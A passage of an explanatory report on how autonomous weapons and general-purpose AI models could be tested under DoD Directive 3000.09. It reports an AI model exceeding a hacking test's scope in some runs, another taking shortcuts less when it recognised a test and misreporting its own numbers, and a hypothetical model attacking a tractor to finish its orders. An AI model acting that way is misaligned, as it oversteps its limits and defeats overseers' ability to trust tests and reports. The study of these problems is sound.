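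The mountain car has only two state variables, position and speed. A munition over a battlefield has many more, including the type and position of every vehicle below, and the model grows quickly with each added variable. The method also needs data from the new environment, which may be enemy territory. It is better suited to checking whether a tested munition can be used in a new region than to replacing the original tests.

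### What formal verification can prove

*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a system has a certain property for every possible input, whereas testing checks only some of them. It works well for much of the munition's ordinary code. Engineers could prove, for example, that the software never issues an attack command when the clock reads more than 30 minutes. The Department of Defense cautions that the method can require too much computation for very large systems, and that it may not suit behavior that involves complex interactions with the physical world.

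A neural network is also a mathematical function, so people can prove that it has certain properties. Guy Katz and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for experimental networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and 300 artificial neurons, the small calculations that make up a network. One property they checked was that when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for a certain piece of advice stays below a fixed value.

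Proof is hard even for networks of that size, because each neuron is either active or inactive for a given input, and a naive check would have to consider 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues avoided examining most of them. Later tools calculate bounds on each layer's outputs instead of checking every combination, and they have proved limited properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters.

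The usual property for an image classifier is *local robustness*. Given a picture x₀ that the classifier labels "tank", the tool tries to prove that the label stays the same for every picture x in which no brightness value differs by more than a small amount ε:

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every brightness value i

For the munition, the proof could rule out errors caused by slight sensor noise in that picture. It wouldn't cover the same tank turned by ten degrees, because turning it changes many brightness values greatly. And if x₀ actually showed a bus, the proof would establish that the classifier also mistakes slightly altered versions of the picture for a tank.

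Larger networks usually require a weaker guarantee. In *randomized smoothing*, a program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the network label each copy, and takes the most common label. Statistics then give a region around the picture in which that label almost certainly doesn't change. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), applied this to networks with hundreds of millions of parameters and obtained correct, guaranteed labels for 71 percent of test pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection. The guarantees covered only tiny changes, which amount to about a third of one step on a 255-step brightness scale when spread evenly over a typical picture.

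None of these methods can prove that the classifier "correctly recognizes a tank". The aircraft networks had inputs with a physical meaning, so engineers could write "far away" as a range of distances. The munition's classifier receives brightness values, and a proof would need a mathematical definition of which combinations of values show a tank. Nobody can write that definition, which is why the developers chose machine learning (section 3). Testing does not need it, because a person can look at each vehicle on the range and say whether it is a tank.

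Engineers could substitute a definition that a computer can handle, such as every picture of a tank that a particular simulator can produce. A proof would then cover the simulated tanks, but not the ways real tanks differ from them.

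## Realistic environments and opponents who adapt

The 299 error-free engagements from section 5 support the example munition's 1 percent error limit only if the trials resemble real use. Testers can't stage every condition, and an enemy has good reason to fight in the untested ones.

### Why a good result may not carry over

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a paper critical of such weapons, describes the common practice of randomly splitting one collection of pictures into training and test sets. Both sets then contain the same coincidences, such as mud around tanks, so the test can't expose a classifier that relies on them.

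The error rate in use is an average over conditions, weighted by the share w of engagements that take place in each:

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Suppose the team flew all its trials around midday, and the munition made wrong strikes in 0.1 percent of engagements. Nobody tested it just after sunrise, when long shadows change the outlines of vehicles, and there it goes wrong in 10 percent. Its operating envelope allows any daylight. If a tenth of real engagements take place just after sunrise, the overall rate is

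0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

The 0.1 percent rate measured in the tests seemed to be a tenth of the limit, yet the munition exceeds the limit in use. More midday flights would not reveal the problem, because they would only measure the 0.1 percent more precisely.

| Share of engagements just after sunrise | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 5.05% |
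| 100% | 10% |

The correct label for a picture can also change while the picture stays the same. Colijn and Podar give new uniforms and new legal definitions as examples. If friendly troops capture enemy tanks and start driving them, a picture once correctly labeled as a target should now be labeled as friendly. Rerunning the old test pictures would not reveal the error, since their labels are out of date too.

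### A model that was confidently wrong

Performance can drop much further than in this example. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition model in remarks that Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The model first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then from another sensor that looked almost straight down for several missiles. Simpson said the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 percent.

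This is an official's recollection, not a published study. The article doesn't give the number of pictures. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from the article which change made performance worse.

The misplaced confidence is the bigger problem for the munition, because it is meant to break off when its score is low (section 3), and the Air Force model's confidence stayed high.

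As far as the article shows, the software didn't malfunction, but its training data didn't include the view it was given. Simpson blamed the data rather than the algorithm, but training data are part of a learned component's design. Other military models are likely to have the same gap, because armed forces have plenty of overhead imagery but much less from other angles, and pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

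### An opponent looks for the gap

Bad weather comes with a frequency that testers can estimate from records. An enemy who notices that the munition does badly at sunrise can move at sunrise every day, which takes the munition from the third row of the table to the last. Against an opponent with a free choice of conditions, the average gives way to the worst case:

e = max(e₁, e₂, …)

A test program that samples conditions by their expected frequency measures the average and may say very little about the maximum.

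The opponent can also keep trying. If an army has 50 ideas for fooling the classifier and each has an independent 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Every munition carries the same frozen classifier, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the others until developers load a new version.

Real opponents have less freedom than this. They often can't tell why a munition missed, and a tank crew that hides too thoroughly can't fight. But the war in Ukraine shows that they do adapt. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says the Russians changed the look of their aircraft to confuse machine vision after Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on air bases. Axe reports in *The Russians Attacked Under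 Fog* that Russian troops attacked under fog in November 2026. The Ukrainians had drones that could see through it, but a few Russians slipped past.

In fog, operators would have to leave the example munition on the ground, because its envelope requires 2 km of visibility. This makes the munition less useful but causes no wrong strikes. Decoys, however, can cause wrong strikes, because the written claim in section 3 counts an attack on a plywood tank as one. An enemy with enough decoys could therefore push the munition past its error limit without putting any civilian at risk. It would be better for a program to count strikes on decoys separately.

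### What "realistic and practicable" leaves out

The Department of Defense does not define "realistic" or "practicable", but the two words let testers leave out tricks that no real opponent could carry out (section 2). For example, researchers can fool a classifier by changing individual pixels in a stored picture, but a tank crew cannot change individual pixels in the image from a munition's camera.

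Testers must limit the capabilities they assume an opponent has, because an opponent with unlimited powers could defeat any weapon and the testing would never end. But that limit changes as opponents learn about the weapon. If a munition fails to explode, enemy engineers may recover a copy of the classifier and try countermeasures on it at leisure. A countermeasure that required inside knowledge when the weapon was fielded could be practical a month later.

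The directive isn't consistent about the limit either. Section 3 repeats the standard but stops at "adaptive adversaries". In the senior review, officials look at performance under "possible adversary actions", which is broader. The definition of failure includes "other enemy countermeasures or actions" without requiring them to be realistic. If an unrealistic countermeasure causes the munition to hit a bus, the weapon has failed under that definition, even though testers may have complied with the policy paragraph when they left that countermeasure out.

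Requiring tests against only realistic countermeasures is sensible, but it creates a loophole if the program seeking the weapon's approval also decides which countermeasures are realistic. The directive doesn't prevent this. An independent team with current intelligence could instead list the countermeasures to test and update the list as adversaries adapt.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defense missile system shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It destroyed a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White.

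The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. American and allied forces deployed about 60 fire units. Over 30 days, nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas these units defended, and Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

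The system was extremely accurate per sortie, shooting down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,500, but its record per engagement was poor, because two of these 11 engagements (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. The mix of targets has the same effect here as it did for the munition near a town in section 3.

The board found several causes. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries received too little information from other radars. Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack but was a "poor match" for airspace full of friendly jets. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers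 had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft.

Human checks did not prevent the F/A-18 shootdown. According to the Central Command summary in the AI Incident Database, the Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a coordination center, which made the same mistake. Accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ. The British blamed the jet's faulty identification equipment, but Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* also mentions an unofficial account in which Patriot misidentified the jet.

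Patriot's failures were partly malfunction and partly the system doing roughly what its designers built it to do, in a war it was not designed for. The board cautions, however, that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. The identification problem was foreseeable, because exercises had already exposed it and planners knew that many friendly aircraft would be flying. Patriot had no learned component, so the problem of mismatch between design conditions and real ones predates machine learning.

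### Machine vision in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have been working on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use against enemy targets. In many of them, a person picks the target and the software keeps the drone on it.

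That help appears to work. A think-tank report covered by Breaking Defense (2025) found that AI raised the odds of a hit "three- or four-fold", largely because the drone no longer depended on constant manual control and a stable radio link. A pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* said that without AI he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 km away. These results are for targets that a human chose, whereas the example munition has to select its own.

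Reports on finding targets are less encouraging. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it suits large offensives against targets that are not hidden. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could see. Developers had trained the AI on footage of Russian tanks in fields, so the misses may be due more to a weak model than to a change in conditions.

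Others are more positive. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. The percentages in Hipp's demonstration were the model's own scores for each vehicle, like the Air Force model's 90 percent, and don't show how often the model is right. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda's Martyshchenko quoted a Ukrainian soldier who said the AI can detect a target a kilometer away that the operator may not see at all.

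All this evidence is about hits and misses. None of these accounts gives a rate for attacks on the wrong object, such as a tractor. Those errors matter most under the standard, though overlooking a camouflaged tank also makes a munition less useful.

Such a rate would be hard to measure in combat. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a reported trial near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, in which 10 drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without a human deciding to strike. A Ukrainian drone developer made the claim, which Kyiv hasn't confirmed. Drones that fly without a link may leave no operator log or video, so even if the trial took place, outsiders have almost no way to check whether the drones hit their intended targets. Combat records for this kind of weapon will therefore tend to undercount wrong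 strikes.

### American trials of boats and drones

Autonomous systems failed publicly several times during US trials in 2025. These failures show how such systems behave when something unplanned happens, although none occurred in a test of target recognition and the directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms.

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, the autonomy software made by Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. The Daily Upside's summary, *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, reports that more than a dozen idled. Crews were still towing the boats to shore at 9 the next morning. Four sailors warned in a report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration.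 The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

It is unclear from public accounts whether the boats idled because of a fault or because the software was designed to idle when it couldn't accept a command. Idling is a reasonable precaution for one boat in open water, but a group of boats idling at once obstructs every other vessel nearby.

Two months later, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials worked on the glitch, another drone boat struck it at speed and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported in August 2025. In a separate test weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. An anonymous source with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external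 autonomy software. The stall looks like an ordinary malfunction, but the collision is harder to classify because nobody has said publicly whether the second boat should have been able to detect and avoid a stationary one.

In November 2025, two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in Florida, one after an 8,000-foot dive, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. An earlier Anduril drone, the Ghost, had struggled in Ukraine. A source told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and Russian jamming could disrupt its flights. Jamming is clearly a realistic and practicable countermeasure, so the Ghost is the clearest case here of a system whose makers underestimated an opponent. Anduril said that everyone had trouble with jamming at first and that an updated model solved the problem.

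The company called the failures "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that test failures are intentional because they help it improve. That is fair, since a program that never sees a failure is probably not testing hard enough. But Reuters couldn't find out how many Altius flights had failed, and without that number outsiders can't tell whether the failures were isolated.

Drone boats have also done well since. A boat made by Saronic, one of the two companies whose boats collided, rescued a downed helicopter crew in 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). That summer, the Navy used the other company's boat in a live-fire exercise for the first time (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

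### Searching for behavior nobody expected

The directive's requirement for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" covers problems like the boats' trouble passing messages between one company's hardware and another's software. The phrase sounds contradictory, since testers can't write a test for something they haven't thought of. Colijn and Podar similarly argue that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure".

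That goes too far. A tester doesn't have to foresee the cause of a wrong strike to recognize one when it happens. Testers can therefore search for bad outcomes and work out the causes afterwards, in three main ways:

- In a *stress test*, they make conditions steadily worse until the weapon fails. They might add dust, then low sun, then a second munition over the same field.
- A *red team* plays the opponent. Its members try to make the munition miss or hit the wrong thing, ideally with no stake in the program's success.
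- In an *automated scenario search*, a program does the looking inside a simulator. It generates, say, 1,000 random scenes and ranks them by how close the munition came to a wrong strike. It then makes small changes to the 50 worst and repeats the process.

The automated search can find very rare problems. If a wrong strike occurs in 1 of 100,000 possible scenes, 1,000 random simulations have about a 1 percent chance of including it. A search that follows near misses has a much better chance, if the near misses lead toward the failure. But the search can only vary what the simulator contains. If nobody modeled friendly troops in captured tanks, it will never place them in a scene.

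Finding nothing is weak evidence because it depends on how good the search was. Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that the munition has a serious hidden weakness, and a red team would find such a weakness 60 percent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists is still

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

The 60 percent figure is a guess. Testers could improve the estimate by planting known faults in copies of the software and counting how many the team finds, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

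They could also compare the weaknesses found by two independent teams. If one team finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. This method tends to underestimate the total, because a weakness that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

Colijn and Podar's argument is stronger for weapons that keep adapting in use, because new behavior can appear after the search for it has ended. Several of the other risks they describe, such as a system resisting being shut down, apply little to a frozen image classifier.

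### Humans and older weapons fail too

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that every weapon and every soldier does worse in unfamiliar conditions. The third friendly-fire incident that the Defense Science Board examined supports them. An American aircrew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

Older software has failed in the same way. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 Americans. A 1992 General Accounting Office report, quoted in The Register (2004), attributed the failure to a software problem. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored each tenth with an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. The error was harmless over the few hours that the designers expected a battery to run. This battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, and its clock was off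 by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the radar searched in the wrong place.

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, may be a case of human failure in which the Tomahawk missile flew where its users sent it. Air Force Times reported that the school's site had once been part of a military compound, and that preliminary findings pointed to target coordinates based on outdated intelligence.

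Few data compare people and machines at the same task. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 for Maven, a system that identifies objects in military imagery. Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The article gives no figure for analysts in those conditions, so it lacks the comparison the defenders' argument depends on. The figures are also two years old, and they measure how accurately images were labeled, not the outcomes of attacks.

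Comparing an autonomous weapon with human crews would help decide what rate of unintended engagements to accept. If crews flying ordinary attack drones hit the wrong thing in 2 of 100 engagements, a limit of 1 in 100 for the weapon looks defensible, but if they do so in 1 of 1,000, that limit looks lax. Even a favorable comparison would not show that the weapon functions as anticipated, since a munition could outperform human crews and still surprise its users.

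Average error rates also hide a difference in how soldiers and classifiers make mistakes. Soldiers vary, so a decoy that fools one crew may not fool the next, and crews warn each other. Identical classifiers tend to make the same mistake everywhere until someone updates them, and then they may all stop.

A fair trial would test human crews and the munition against the same vehicles, in the same weather, with the same red team trying to fool both. The crews and the munition would each need about 2,300 engagements for the trial to reliably distinguish a 1 percent error rate from a 2 percent rate. Reusable drones could make that affordable, but no trial of this kind appears to have been published.

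## Applying the standard to general-purpose AI models

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that developers train for many tasks instead of one. The best-known examples are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, which take in text and often pictures and produce text, code or commands. Testers have to decide what to measure before they can judge such a model, whereas they can judge the example munition's classifier by counting how often it mistakes something else for an armored vehicle.

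### No single function and no fixed range of inputs

Suppose engineers replace the munition's classifier with a general-purpose model. The model receives the camera images and the operator's typed order, and it returns one of three commands: keep searching, dive or break off.

Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to have "explicit, well-defined uses" (section 2). A general-purpose model doesn't come with any, so the program has to define them. Commanders then have to keep to those uses, because the Department of Defense requires them to use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing (paragraph 2.12.a). If the tests covered only armored vehicles, an operator isn't allowed to order the model to hunt for radar trucks. An older classifier with no label for radar trucks couldn't have carried out that order. A general-purpose model would probably search for them, so the limit now depends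 on the people using the software.

Both kinds of model accept far more possible inputs than anyone could test. But the classifier's inputs all come from one camera looking down at open country, so testers can collect a reasonable sample. The orders that tired soldiers might type to a general-purpose model are much harder to sample. The enemy can also supply inputs. A model that reads text in pictures might treat words painted on a roof as an instruction, and painting them there is a realistic and practicable countermeasure.

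A model's error rate may also depend on how an order is worded. "Attack tanks only when no civilians are nearby" and "Do not attack tanks when civilians are nearby" rule out the same attacks, but the model may follow one more reliably than the other. If testers suspect this, they can't pool results across wordings. Supporting the munition's 1 percent error limit separately for 20 wordings would take 20 × 299, or 5,980, error-free engagements.

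Engineers can remove much of this difficulty by narrowing the model's job. They could freeze the model, replace typed orders with a menu of tested ones, and use ordinary code to reject any output except the three commands. Testers could then treat the model as a very large learned component and use the methods from sections 4 and 5. This would give up the flexibility that was the main reason to use such a model. The standard can apply to a particular weapon that contains a general-purpose model, but it is hard to say what it would mean for the model alone to "function as anticipated".

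### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic's contracts excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop those exclusions.

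Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 26, 2026) that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that take humans out of selecting and engaging targets entirely. He thought such weapons "may prove critical" to national defense and did not oppose them in principle. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

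In the Pentagon's first response, spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department does not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the magazine Security Management. The department wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, made a fuller case in a podcast after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two of his scenarios. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to make out the target. In the other, a laser shoots down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep. Michael considered an autonomous response to the missile low-risk because it would take place in space. He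 said Anthropic had offered exceptions for such cases, but that they don't work because "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military will use AI for. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks.

Michael's scenarios are a fair reply to a blanket exclusion, since the consequences of an error differ enormously between a missile interceptor and a munition that searches for targets over farmland. The directive also ties the rigor of testing to the consequences of an unintended engagement, but it would still require tests in both scenarios. The laser would be exempt from the senior review only if an operator was awake to supervise it. Hitting a missile in space also may not require a language model.

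Amodei's statement gave no test results or error rates, and SecurityWeek quotes none from Michael. Test results might not have settled the dispute anyway, because the two men disagreed mainly about who should judge reliability. If the directive's tests work, they should stop any weapon as unreliable as Amodei fears, and a contractual ban would mainly block weapons that pass. But the tests are set by internal policy, which the department can rewrite, and Michael's own office oversees developmental testing, so a vendor has some reason not to rely on the tests alone.

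### OpenAI's contract and the standard

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after Amodei's statement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a contract clause that cites Directive 3000.09 by number and date and paraphrases the standard. The paraphrase differs from the original in several ways.

| | Directive 3000.09, policy paragraph | OpenAI's contract |
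|---|---|---|
| What testing must do | "provide sufficient confidence" | "ensure" |
| Required behavior | "function as anticipated" | "perform as intended" |
| Setting | "realistic operational environments" | "realistic environments" |
| Opponents | "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" | No mention |
| Scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems | AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" |

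Read literally, the contract is stricter than the directive about mistaken strikes. Commanders can anticipate an occasional wrong strike without intending it (section 3), so a munition that hits a bus once in 200 engagements could function as anticipated without always performing as intended. The contract is looser about opponents, since a test without jamming or decoys might still count as realistic. These differences may have little effect, because the contract's sentence begins with "Per DoD Directive 3000.09", which suggests it is meant to restate the directive rather than replace it.

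OpenAI lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines, but the relevant contract clause forbids this only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't require a person to control each attack, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass the reviews. The clause might therefore not prohibit using OpenAI technology to direct an approved weapon.

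OpenAI also relies on running its models only in the cloud, with safety software that it controls and cleared staff who monitor their use. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. In practice, that argument is sound for the example munition, which has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the computer is. A model in a data center could pick targets for drones that have a working link.

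OpenAI also says that its contract holds the department to today's policies even if they change later, which matters now that the White House has ordered a rewrite of the directive. In the published contract language, however, only the sentence on testing cites the 2023 version, while the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

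Amodei worried mainly that a model would do the job badly, while Michael feared that it would stop doing it. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael reacting to the military's dependence on Claude by asking "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight.

*Performance* is how well a model does a task when it is doing what its users want. *Propensity* is what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as when its instructions conflict or nobody appears to be watching. The munition's original classifier has almost no propensities because it only scores pictures, but a general-purpose model that plans and acts does have them.

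In a 2026 test of hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its publicly released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations. A scorer who checked only whether the model retrieved the data could have missed these actions. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11 to 35 percent. That rate applies to one hacking task, so it doesn't predict how often a model in a weapon would exceed its orders.

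The munition might be ordered to destroy three armored vehicles by dawn in an area that contains only two. A model with a strong tendency to complete its task might attack a tractor as the third. The run-time monitor from section 4 wouldn't catch this, since the tractor is inside the area and the time limit hasn't passed. Performance tests wouldn't reveal it either if they always included enough armored vehicles.

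Whether "function as anticipated" covers such behavior depends on which of the readings from section 3 applies. All four cover performance.

| Reading | Does it cover propensity? |
|---|---|
| Specification | Only if the specification has rules of conduct, such as what to do when orders conflict |
| Commander | Yes, because commanders expect a weapon to stay within its orders |
| Prediction | Only if testers forecast how the model would behave in such situations |
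| Rate | Only if testers count actions outside the orders as well as wrong strikes |

Whether the refusal in Michael's example meets the standard depends on how the standard is read. If the developer built the model to refuse certain attacks and said so in the specification, the model is working as specified when it refuses. But a commander who didn't know about the rule would see a weapon that failed in the middle of a battle. Telling operators about the rule beforehand would make the refusal anticipated under both readings, but it wouldn't satisfy Michael, who wants no such refusals at all.

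The directive's broad definition of "failure" and its rule on emergent behavior (sections 1 and 3) suggest that the standard covers a model's propensities as well as its performance. A family in a bus is in the same danger whether the model misread the picture or took a shortcut. A program that tested only performance would therefore leave part of the standard unmet, although the directive gives no method for testing propensity.

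### Models that recognize a test

Testing for propensity is difficult if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and it is becoming more common in advanced models. Anthropic examines records of its models' behavior in simulated situations, using tools that read some of a model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43 percent of the records, Anthropic's automated judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent.

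cheema objects that Anthropic reports little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A small experiment gives one answer for a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, then added one sentence to the prompt explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which the model took the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57 and 53 percent).

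This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. In the same post, peralice reports that Fable 5.2 sometimes claimed to have used different numbers from the ones in its code. A test team should therefore keep separate recordings rather than rely on a model's own account of what it attacked and why.

Test recognition weakens the statistics in section 5. Suppose the model recognizes a share a of the trials as tests and makes no wrong strikes in those. Only the other trials carry information about its error rate in use, so after n error-free trials the rate that testers can rule out at 95 percent confidence is about

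3 / ((1 − a)n)

With 299 trials and a = 0, this is the familiar 1 percent. If the model recognizes 90 percent of the trials, the figure rises to 10 percent. If it recognizes all of them, no number of trials is enough.

A model could recognize a test range from its coordinates, the dummies in place of civilians, and the same few target vehicles every day. Testers could hide some of these clues or feed the model recorded inputs from real operations. They could also use peralice's method and run each scenario twice, once with a sentence identifying it as a test. A difference between the two error rates would be a clear warning that test results might not predict the model's behavior in operations. If there were no difference, the model might be behaving consistently, or it might have recognized the test both times.

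Researchers have not solved this problem for the models' ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argued that catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, was unlikely. It presented the argument as a series of claims, rather like an assurance case, and acknowledged that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

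Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though they write that they changed none of their conclusions. Their reason for reassurance is of little use to a weapons program, because a model that controls an armed munition can kill the wrong people without the great skill it would need to cause a catastrophe from inside a software company.

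The standard doesn't require a program to rule out misalignment. It requires sufficient confidence that wrong strikes are rare enough, and a model with odd tendencies could still stay within a limit of 1 in 100. For a model narrowed to three possible commands, that may be a good answer to concerns about misalignment. But the evidence that a model meets the limit comes from tests, and it holds only if the model behaves the same way outside them.

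### Models that recommend targets

Militaries already use general-purpose models, mostly outside weapons. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. A model that runs only in the cloud, like OpenAI's, is best suited to the same kind of work. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and any system that is not a weapon system (paragraph 1.1.b), so the standard may not apply to these uses.

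The boundary of what the standard covers can be arbitrary. When software that finds and ranks possible targets is part of a semi-autonomous munition, the standard applies to it. If the same software runs on a computer at headquarters, and an officer passes its recommendations to a pilot, the standard may apply only to the pilot's weapon. According to Just Security, such cases are likely to become more common, because individual weapons could become parts of a larger network that has most of its autonomy outside the weapons.

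Maven, the system from section 6 that identifies objects in military imagery, illustrates the gap. Suppose such a system labels a school bus as a missile launcher, an analyst accepts the label, and a guided bomb hits the bus. The bomb functioned as anticipated because it struck the target a person selected, but the error came from software that the standard may not cover.

Human review of each recommendation is the usual reply, and its protection depends on how good the checks are. Maven was right about 60 percent of the time in the Pentagon's 2024 figures. If a system with that accuracy recommended 100 targets, 40 would be wrong. To keep wrong strikes to 1 in 100, analysts who accepted all 60 correct recommendations would have to catch about 98.5 percent of the wrong ones. Catching 95 percent would let 2 wrong targets through with the 60 right ones, or about 3 in 100. An operational test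 could measure how many errors analysts catch under time pressure, but if the directive doesn't apply, it doesn't require one.

Other guidance only partly fills the gap. The department's manual on testing AI-enabled systems covers more than weapons, but for now it excludes generative AI (section 4), including large language models.

### The House proposal to cover mission planning

A bill in Congress would extend the policy to such systems. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Secretary of Defense a year to update the department's policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The bill's examples include operational planning, target development, recommendations to attack, and *weaponeering* (choosing the weapons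 for a target). The committee approved the bill, including this section, in June 2026, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

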